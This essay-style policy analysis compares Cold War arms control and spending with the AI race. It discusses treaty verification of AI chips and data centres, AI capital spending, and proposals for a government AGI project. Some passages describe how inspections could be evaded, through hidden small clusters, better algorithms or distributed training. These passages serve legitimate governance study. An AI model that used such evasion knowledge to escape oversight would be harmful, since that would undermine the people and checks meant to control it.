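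The Americans destroyed their stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories, according to Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always discussed them together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes.

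The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators had no good way to check for cheating anyway, because the steel tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. American officials accepted this partly because they thought germ weapons had so little military value that a country would gain little by cheating.

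### The programme behind the treaty

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided, at some point between 1969 and 1971, to do the opposite of what Nixon had done. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and some scientists saw a military programme as the way to bring genetic engineering into the country. From about 1972, Soviet scientists tried to create bacteria and viruses that would work better as weapons than anything found in nature. Zilinskas learned much of this from scientists who had worked in the civilian part of the programme. The official documents are still secret, so the leaders' reasons remain uncertain.

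The Soviet defence ministry ran five laboratories. Nearly 50 more institutes and factories worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory at the time of the leak.

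Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. The same year Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered the work to stop.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical case against restraint. The United States signed a treaty banning biological weapons and set an example by destroying its own before the treaty required it to. The Soviet Union cheated for about 17 years, and even an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city did not expose the cheating. A defector eventually did, but no government can count on one turning up in time.

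### What the cheating was worth

The Soviet Union seems to have gained very little from the programme. It never used the new weapons in a war, as far as anyone knows, and it could not frighten other countries with weapons it denied having. The programme's only confirmed victims were Soviet citizens. The weapons might have mattered in a war between the superpowers, but nobody outside the Russian military knows how its planners meant to use them.

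A related reason that restraint did the United States little harm is that it still had thousands of nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones. If its safety had depended on matching the Soviet biological arsenal, it would have been in serious danger throughout the 1970s and 1980s without knowing it. AI would be different if superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, as some people expect, because a country could not then safely give it up while a rival cheated.

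The lack of inspections also did harm by leaving honest countries unable to prove that they were honest. Soviet officials appear to have increased their production of anthrax because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The Americans were partly to blame. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that in the late 1960s they had run a deception campaign suggesting that they had a secret germ programme, which the historians call "a horrendous mistake". It is unclear, though, whether Soviet leaders would have believed even their own inspectors.

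Some of the doubt remains. Zilinskas points out that Russia's military biology institutes are still closed to outsiders and argues that parts of the offensive programme survive.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stricter checks on cheating in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors could also visit bases at short notice, and for 13 years each country kept a team at one of the other's missile factories.

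The American team was at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The plant had stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, with a very similar first stage. The inspectors measured everything leaving the gate that was big enough to hold an SS-20, and they had an X-ray machine to look inside the canisters. They could check whether SS-20s were leaving the plant without walking around the factory.

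The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and five years later the United States left the treaty. This is only weak evidence that inspectors keep countries honest, because the missile came from a different company and inspectors still at Votkinsk might well have missed it.

Missiles were easier to police than germs because they were built in large factories and had no civilian use, and because inspectors could measure them without learning many other secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a tradeoff between transparency and security. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this is hardest when outsiders can't tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when a country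 uses it widely, because inspectors then have to see more and so learn more secrets.

Inspections for biological weapons can reveal legitimate secrets and still miss cheating. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the system would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets and still fail to catch cheats.

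### Can outsiders recognise a superintelligence project?

Katzke and Futerman use this research to make a hopeful argument about AI. They accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because hospitals, banks and armies will all use similar systems. But they think a project to build superintelligence would stand out, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. And since nobody has a superintelligence yet, no economy depends on one. Governments could keep the chips that train such systems separate from the chips that run their military AI, so inspectors would not need to go near military secrets.

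The same chips can do civilian and military work, so a satellite can find a data centre but can't show what the machines inside are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper on monitoring data centres, describes computing power as having far more civilian uses than the uranium and plutonium in nuclear treaties. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

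Better algorithms are a harder problem. If researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a site that was too small to worry about becomes dangerous. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that this, or training spread over many sites, could make a superintelligence project much harder to control. Their claim is reasonable for how companies build AI today, but a treaty would have to work for years, even if those methods change.

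They also argue that verification need not be perfect. In their trust dilemma, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Let p be the chance that the rival is keeping its promise. Holding back has an expected value of 10p, and racing has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%, so inspections need to provide only limited confidence that the rival is complying.

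This result depends on assigning 0 to a country that holds back while its rival secretly builds a superintelligence. If that country gets −40 instead, holding back is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) and is the better choice only if p exceeds about 84%. Katzke and Futerman are right that larger benefits from mutual restraint make weaker verification acceptable. But a larger loss from being cheated makes it less acceptable, and people who want to race fear that loss. If American nuclear weapons would still deter a rival that had superintelligence, as Fearon argues, the −40 is too pessimistic.

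### Counting the chips

The easiest place to start tracking AI chips is at the factories that make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors who recorded every chip leaving a few factories would know how many they had to find later. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also require monitoring of the machines that make chips. The commentary on *Article VI* suggests stricter limits on those machines than on the chips, which last only a few years, because a country could otherwise join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then leave.

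After that, inspectors have to know where the chips are. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests visits like those under the START nuclear arms reduction treaty. Inspectors would count the chips and look for tampering. They could also leave cameras to check that no chips left the building, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could use immediately.

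A newer method checks a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A cheat could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares this method with older ones.

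| Method | How established it is | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the site | Established | Invasive |
| Inspectors examine the site by video | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Servers time the chip's answers | Novel | Not invasive |
| Officials compare a customer's declared use with its business | Relatively established | Not invasive |

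The paper proposes testing these methods on American export controls before anyone relies on them for a treaty. This is sensible, since the United States wants to find smuggled chips anyway. But it may also lead people in China to distrust the methods. Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in May 2025 that would require controlled chips to report their location, and Fudan University discusses the bills alongside other American demands on Chinese buyers. A Chinese official might find it hard to see a device designed to keep chips out of China as neutral treaty equipment.

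The last step is to find out what the chips are doing. Article VII of the same draft treaty lists several ways, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. These measurements help because a large training run keeps thousands of chips working together and exchanging data for weeks, while the work of answering customers' questions rises and falls with demand. The owner would also have to declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work on their own machines to see whether the results matched. Lying would be risky if the owner couldn't predict which pieces the inspectors would choose.

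### What the inspectors would miss

A country that wanted to cheat would avoid the monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects large clusters to be found under a treaty but warns that small secret ones could escape detection. The country could use them to develop better algorithms and then apply those algorithms there. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, describes the general difficulty as an unequal burden of proof, because a country can show what it is doing much more easily than what it is not doing.

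The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers whether a cheat could train a leading model on ordinary phones and laptops instead of AI chips. It cites an estimate that this would take 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world, which even the Chinese government could not link together in secret. The largest training run spread over many sites has so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, so for now a cheat needs AI chips. Whether a few thousand chips would be enough depends on how fast algorithms improve, which outsiders cannot inspect.

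Governments could try to monitor the research as well as the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses software that would scan everything people type into AI systems, and the systems' replies, for signs of forbidden work. This might catch some cheating, but it would also mean searching the private messages of hundreds of millions of people and the trade secrets of most large companies. That would be far more intrusive than the inspections the Soviet Union accepted at Votkinsk.

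If two governments could not agree on how to monitor working chips, they could use a very simple check instead: switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the machines had no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls this a last resort because it would also end the ordinary services that people pay for. Governments that want to keep using AI need the subtler methods, which are not ready. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop where engineers were still planning small demonstrations of devices that tap a data centre's network.

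### The treaties that depend on it

Several proposals published in 2026 assume that someone will finish this work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist.

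The best-known proposal is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described how a race could end in disaster. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, buyers and data centres must register and accept inspections. The chips eventually carry software that lets either government halt them, so neither has to trust the other's intentions. Astral Codex Ten compares the burden to American rules on drugs like Xanax, which annoy doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a police state. Plan A would also put computing centres in countries outside the agreement, with the American and Chinese militaries watching them, according to *5 Plan A scenarios*.

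Under Plan A, companies keep building stronger AI systems up to a limit that rises each year, and they must publish their research. A secret project would therefore have to outpace their progress to gain a lead, whereas under a complete halt even slow progress would put it ahead. But publishing the research also gives the secret project the best algorithms. If those algorithms make large data centres unnecessary, inspectors will be looking in the wrong places. Plan A depends on computing power remaining the main obstacle, and it expresses more confidence in this than some of its critics do.

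MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a much smaller first step. Experts would agree in advance on a threshold that marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. When a panel confirmed that AI had crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. The pause itself would need almost no verification, because a rival that cheated would gain at most a month, though that could be a large lead if AI were already improving itself. Any agreement reached at the convention would need the same inspections as the other treaties, and there would be very little time to set them up.

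Detecting cheating also doesn't necessarily stop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which, under some conditions, the leading country prefers to pause even if its rival does not, because it fears a catastrophe more than losing. The country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Perfect inspections would not change this, since the leader would still not want to race if it knew its rival was cheating. To stop the rival, the leader would have to threaten a punishment other than racing, or persuade the rival that the danger was real.

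Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could simply order all this. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the courts would hear the lawsuits. The plan's defenders don't expect governments to adopt it before 2028 or 2029, when they think the danger will be too obvious to ignore. But an inspection system takes time to build and test, so work would have to start well before then. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to begin preparing such a system.

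## What the arms race cost and what the AI race costs

Even without a treaty, a race can end because one side runs out of money. Many people believe the Cold War ended this way, with the United States outspending the Soviet Union until it collapsed. In autumn 2026 several well-known writers argued that money could also decide the AI race.

### What the United States spent on nuclear weapons

The American government never kept a full account of what its nuclear weapons cost. A team at the Brookings Institution spent four years estimating it for the book *Atomic Audit*. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, by the team's director (Schwartz, 1998), puts the total from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or about $98 billion a year. Dismantling old weapons and cleaning up the waste would bring it to $5.8 trillion.

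The bombs were fairly cheap. About 86% of the money went on the planes, missiles and submarines that carried them, on defences, and on the systems for aiming and controlling them. Schwartz calls the total a minimum. The biggest unknown is how much to count for army and navy units that had both nuclear and ordinary weapons. The team counted 15% of their cost, and counting 20% would add $400 billion.

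Nuclear weapons took about 29% of American military spending in those years, according to *Nuclear Reckoning* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. American output averaged roughly $3.7 trillion a year in 1996 dollars, so nuclear weapons took about 2.6% of output and the armed forces as a whole about 9%.

Much of this spending was waste. In 1957 the head of the Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, when the United States already had almost six times as many warheads. In 1974 the defense secretary asked for forces that could destroy 70% of the industry the Soviet Union would need to recover from a war. His staff thought he meant 70% of every factory, which created demand for perhaps several thousand extra weapons, and nobody noticed the mistake for years. The United States paid for the arms race for half a century and still became much richer.

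### What the Soviet Union spent

Nobody knows how much of its output the Soviet Union spent on its armed forces.

| Estimate | Military share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Official budget, 1988 | 2–3% |
| Gorbachev's corrected figure, 1989 | 8–9% |
| CIA, before 1976 | 6–8% |
| CIA, after its 1976 revision | 11–13% |
| CIA, late 1980s | 15–17% |
| Highest estimates by outside analysts and Soviet leaders | 20% or more |

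The official Soviet budget left out most weapons purchases and research, so the CIA counted tanks, missiles and soldiers and worked out what they would cost in roubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate, mostly because it had learned that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had assumed, so each weapon cost more. It had found hardly any additional weapons.

The size of the Soviet economy is also uncertain. If the armed forces cost 100 billion roubles and output was 700 billion, the burden was 14% of output. If official statistics overstated output and it was really 500 billion, the burden was 20%.

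American military spending was about 14% of output in 1953, at the end of the Korean War, and 9% in 1968, during the Vietnam War. It fell below 5% in the late 1970s and reached about 6% under Reagan. The Soviet economy was at most about half the size of the American one, so the Soviet Union had to spend at least twice as large a share of its output to match American spending.

### Whether the arms race bankrupted the Soviet Union

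In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Supporters of the bankruptcy theory say it forced Soviet leaders into a contest in computing and electronics that they could not afford. The arms industry already took many of the Soviet Union's best engineers, the economy was growing slowly, and the price of oil, the country's main export, fell by about half in 1986. That October Mikhail Gorbachev told colleagues that unless they made concessions, they would be drawn into an arms race and lose it, because the country was already at its limit. He clearly wanted to cut military spending to help the economy.

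But Soviet documents show that the government did not try to match Star Wars, the planned American missile shield. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, used the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms policy. Podvig found that the Soviet Union approved a large research package in 1985, but much of it was projects that weapons designers already wanted. Officials soon chose cheaper countermeasures, such as missiles that could get past a shield and weapons to attack its satellites. In 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without getting any limit on Star Wars.

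The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out in 1994 that, according to the CIA's revised figures, Soviet military spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s. If so, Reagan's build-up can't have bankrupted the Soviet Union by making it spend more.

Decades of high military spending very likely weakened the Soviet economy, and this version of the theory is more defensible. But the Soviet Union had sustained that spending since at least the 1960s, and its finances collapsed after 1988, when Gorbachev was already cutting the armed forces. The government ran large deficits and printed money to cover them, half-finished reforms left shops empty, and the republics stopped obeying Moscow. A poor dictatorship can sustain high military spending for a very long time. By American estimates, North Korea spends more than a fifth of its output on its armed forces,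 and its government has survived.

The arms race made the Soviet Union poorer and gave Gorbachev a reason to seek change, but it probably did not bring down the state by itself. Outspending China until it gives up would also be harder, because China's economy is much larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy ever was.

### The bomb, the Moon and the data centres

The simplest way to compare programmes from different periods is to divide each one's annual cost by the country's output that year. The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion up to August 1945, which Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2008) converts to $20 billion in 1996 dollars. Apollo cost about $25 billion, not adjusted for inflation. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, most of which now goes on data centres.

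| Programme | Cost in one year | American output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.9 billion | $224 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | $815 billion | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons, average for 1940–96 (1996 dollars) | $98 billion | $3.7 trillion | 2.6% |
| Four technology companies, 2025 (spent) | $410 billion | $31 trillion | 1.3% |
| Four technology companies, 2026 (planned) | $725 billion | $32 trillion | 2.3% |

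The company figures come from a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. The 2025 total comes from audited annual accounts. The 2026 total adds up plans that the companies can change, and Amazon and Alphabet both raised theirs in July.

These figures include spending outside the United States and on some ordinary warehouses and computers, and they leave out every other company. Even if only two thirds of the 2026 total went to AI in the United States, that would be 1.5% of US output, nearly four times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

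Plans for later years are larger still. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years. If all of it were spent in the United States, it would take about 5% of output, not far below the military share under Reagan. Mint's *AI boom* puts the total at more than $10 trillion if every current plan goes ahead.

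### Why AI might pay for itself

The United States could probably afford to spend 2.3% of its output on AI for decades, since it spent more than that on nuclear weapons. But taxpayers had no choice about paying for warheads, which earned nothing. Investors in AI expect to get their money back, and they can stop investing at any time.

Unlike Cold War arsenals, data centres bring in revenue. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters had reported, from one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. Companies usually calculate such figures by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, and no auditor had published a check of either one. The figures suggest extremely fast growth, since OpenAI's comparable figure for 2024 was $6 billion. A second *Foreign Affairs* article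 that autumn, which Minval Politika published in Russian, said that AI companies' revenue was three times what earlier digital technologies had reached at the same stage.

They need this growth because the equipment quickly wears out or becomes obsolete. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) contrasts AI companies with earlier internet businesses, which could add users at almost no cost. An AI company pays for computing every time someone asks a question, and it has to keep buying new chips.

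Suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a return of r. To pay them back in equal instalments, it needs a yearly profit, after electricity and wages, of

Kr / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With K at $725 billion, r at 8% and n at 5, this comes to about $180 billion a year. If the equipment lasts ten years, the figure falls to about $108 billion. Either figure covers only one year's spending, and if the companies spend as much the next year, they will need the same amount again.

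OpenAI and Anthropic together had reported sales of about $135 billion a year, and they had to pay their own running costs out of that. The comparison is rough because the technology companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as through better advertising. Sales would have to grow several times over to justify the spending, which is possible because they roughly tripled in each of the last two years. Only a much longer boom would justify several more years of building at this rate.

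### What happens if investors leave

The four big companies can pay for much of this themselves. Their businesses brought in somewhat under $600 billion in cash in 2025, less than they planned to spend in 2026, and they are borrowing to cover some of the difference. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion more for a data centre in Louisiana through a separate company, which kept that debt off Meta's accounts.

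OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in November 2025, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, while Anthropic forecast that it would break even that year. Both have since sold more than they expected and promised to buy far more computing power, so the forecasts are now a poor guide to their losses.

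Competition to be first makes overspending more likely. *AI boom* predicts that only two or three companies will succeed, although many more are trying. Suppose that five companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion to the winner. If each correctly puts its chance of winning at one in five, each should spend at most $200 billion, for a total of no more than $1 trillion. If each puts its chance at two in five, each could spend up to $400 billion, for a total of $2 trillion. The missile gap led to overspending in much the same way, although the Americans overestimated their rival rather than themselves.

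The second *Foreign Affairs* article cites a 2018 study that found the most radical inventions of the past two centuries all came with a stock market bubble. Many investors lost their money even though the inventions were real. A crash in AI would affect much more than the AI companies, because so much of the economy now depends on their spending. In July 2025, Mint's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar AI boom?* reported an estimate that the boom had produced a third of America's growth in the latest quarter.

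A crash might not end the race, though. Railway companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, but the tracks stayed, and stronger companies bought them cheaply. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that the largest AI companies could absorb their rivals in the same way. With fewer competitors, the survivors might have more time for safety, but they would be harder for a government to control.

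### Who can finance a long race

Ferguson published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 20 October 2026 with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In the translation on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they suggest that the decisive question in the AI race may be who can pay for it, rather than who reaches AGI first.

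One paper compares the United States and China to empires, which it says more often exhaust themselves than fall to a rival. Its closest parallel to AI is the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, which was so much better than earlier ships that it made Britain's own fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. British naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914, just as the government was starting to pay old-age pensions. The paper concludes that a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle to have all three.

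According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the essay's main evidence about the United States is that in 2024 it spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion). Ferguson treats this as a sign of decline. On current trends, interest would be twice the defence budget by 2036. Harold James, an economic historian, adds that American debt has passed $40 trillion and that foreigners are becoming less willing to lend.

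Britain's naval race with Germany is weaker evidence than it seems that arms races ruin a country's finances. Britain raised taxes to pay for both warships and pensions, and it stayed ahead of Germany, which had largely given up the race by 1912. The two world wars ruined British finances, so the example may instead show that wars cost far more than arms races.

Interest could overtake American defence spending more easily in 2024 because defence was only about 3% of output, half its share under Reagan. The economist Andrew Watt objects that debts in a country's own currency are not "a crushing burden" because the government can always issue the money to pay them. He thinks the real limit is how many workers, machines and materials a country has. He is right that such a government need not default, but printing money freely would cause inflation, as it did in the Soviet Union's last years.

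Public debt matters to AI companies mainly because the government competes with them for loans and can push up interest rates. Mint's *This is when the federal debt actually matters* says that Japan overtook American chipmakers in the 1980s partly because its banks lent cheaply and patiently, and warns that China could now have the same advantage. By the repayment formula, a rise in interest from 4% to 6% adds about 6% to the yearly cost of chips that last five years and about 26% to the yearly cost of a power line that lasts thirty. Expensive borrowing would therefore hurt the electricity supply more than the purchase of chips.

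### Chinese state money

The Chinese government has a draft plan, first reported by Bloomberg, to spend $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres, funded mostly by long-term government bonds. That is $59 billion a year, or about 0.3% of China's output, compared with 2.3% for the four American companies. The Chinese figure is planned spending and excludes what Chinese companies spend. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists an $8 billion national AI fund set up in 2025.

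State lenders can tolerate losses for longer than private investors can. A Chinese state bank can keep lending to a data centre that loses money, and no shareholder can stop it. This also lets waste continue for longer, as it did when Chinese local governments borrowed trillions of dollars for property and infrastructure. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* says that Chinese industrial policy builds real capacity but holds down companies' market value, which makes it harder for them to raise money from private investors. American companies can raise far more as long as people believe that AI will make the economy much more productive. They also benefit from foreign demand for dollars, which lets the United States borrow on good terms.

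China is therefore less likely to have a crash and more likely to spend too little. If American investors lost confidence, China could end up with the steadier programme despite starting with much less money.

### Power and chips

A large budget doesn't help if there isn't enough electricity to buy. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where many data centres wait years for a grid connection. The price of electricity matters less, because it is a small part of a data centre's cost. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $610 million at $70 each. Industry estimates in 2025 put the cost of building and equipping such a site at about $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a year on the assumptions above. If electricity cost half as much in China, the saving would be under 3% of that annual cost.

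Delay costs much more. On the same assumptions, a finished data centre that can't get power loses about $1 billion a month. China's real advantage is connecting new sites quickly, but it can't buy enough of the best chips to fill them.

American companies can get the best chips, but only as fast as a few factories can make them. *AI and Global Security* lists the number of these factories and of chip-printing machines among the limits on the race. When supply can't grow, extra money mostly raises prices. Total spending is therefore an unreliable measure of how fast either country is moving, just as budgets in the 1970s were a poor guide to the number of warheads.

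### Signs that the spending can't last

AI spending would clearly be unsustainable if sales stopped growing while the companies were still building. A fall in spending would be weaker evidence, since companies might have found cheaper ways to train their models. It would also be a bad sign if, for two or three years, the big companies spent more than they earned while lenders asked for higher interest.

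Some of the answers will come from audited accounts. Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it has to publish accounts of its sales and losses. These may also show how much of its revenue comes from companies that have invested in it. Such deals are common in AI. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. The sales are real but would shrink if the investment stopped. Companies will also have to say how long they expect their chips to last. If they cut the figure from six years to three, a data centre that seemed profitable could turn out to be losing money.

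In China, the signs would be state data centres with few customers and banks that keep extending loans borrowers cannot repay, though neither would necessarily make the government stop.

The American government could also take over the funding if investors left, as it would under the 2024 proposal for a state AGI programme. It could afford the cost, around 2% of economic output, and might decide it had no choice if it still believed it was in a race. Taxpayers would then pay for data centres, as they once paid for missiles, even if the data centres made no profit.

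## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and the case that it defeats itself

If investors gave up on AI and the American government still wanted to be first, it would have to develop the technology itself. An official body had already recommended a government programme in November 2024, when investors were still eager. A month later, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a programme would endanger the country that ran it, even if its supporters were right about what superintelligence could do.

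### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade and rivalry with China affect American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, and it has no power to make policy. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. In the first, as MeriTalk reported, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

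The Commission wanted Congress to provide long-term contracts and money for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage that a reader quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion. It also asked the Defense Department to give the programme national priority, but offered no investment plan.

The Commission defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass humans in every area of thought and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Such systems would be close to superintelligence, so arguments about a race to superintelligence also apply to this proposal.

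The evidence for the proposal was mostly about technology in general. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by critical technology. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, added that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. Both claims may be true, but a country can be level with its rival in batteries or biotechnology without having an AGI project. Critics said at the time that there was little evidence China had one.

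Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February. It described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little interest from Congress or the Trump administration in regulating AI companies.

### Aschenbrenner's project and the Genesis Mission

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essays that the US government would run some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could manage superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies. In his forecast, the leading companies more or less volunteer to merge their research, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. The government would not have to own the companies, which could work for it as arms manufacturers do.

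The nearest thing to an AGI Manhattan Project so far, at least in name, is the Genesis Mission. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where scientists could train AI models and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

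| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI first | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Department | Defense, to give it priority | Energy, to run it |
| Money | New funding and long-term contracts | Whatever Congress appropriates |
| AI companies | Contractors in a race to AGI | Partners supplying models and computing |

The order did not set AGI as a goal, so it matches the recommendation mainly in its comparison with the wartime project. The private build-up is a better match, although the government does not direct it. Several of the companies openly want AGI, and they are spending a much larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project did.

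Other decisions also look inconsistent with a Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting drive targeted all recently hired federal staff for dismissal, including most of those working on AI. A government about to build AGI would have been recruiting them. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most people in American politics wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. That still describes American policy fairly well, although the language has become more ambitious.

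### What the racers have to assume

Katzke and Futerman accept what a supporter of the race has to believe and ask what follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming or that it would escape control. A supporter therefore can't answer them just by being more optimistic about the technology.

Supporters of an AGI Manhattan Project have to believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because otherwise coming second would be tolerable. They also have to believe that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If China's leaders had no idea what superintelligence could do, they would have no reason to race for it.

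Katzke and Futerman also assume that states care above all about survival, a view political scientists call defensive realism. They think it fits the usual case for racing, in which the United States builds superintelligence to avoid being at China's mercy, not to conquer anyone. They argue from these assumptions that a race would risk war, loss of control of the technology, and damage to democracy at home.

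### War and the problem of secrecy

If superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack, and each one undermines the case for racing.

If China did not realise what superintelligence could do, the United States would have no rival to beat. The Americans would struggle to hide their progress, because a project this size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and foreign governments would notice both. If China instead held back from attacking because it expected to win, the race would be very close, and the Americans would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

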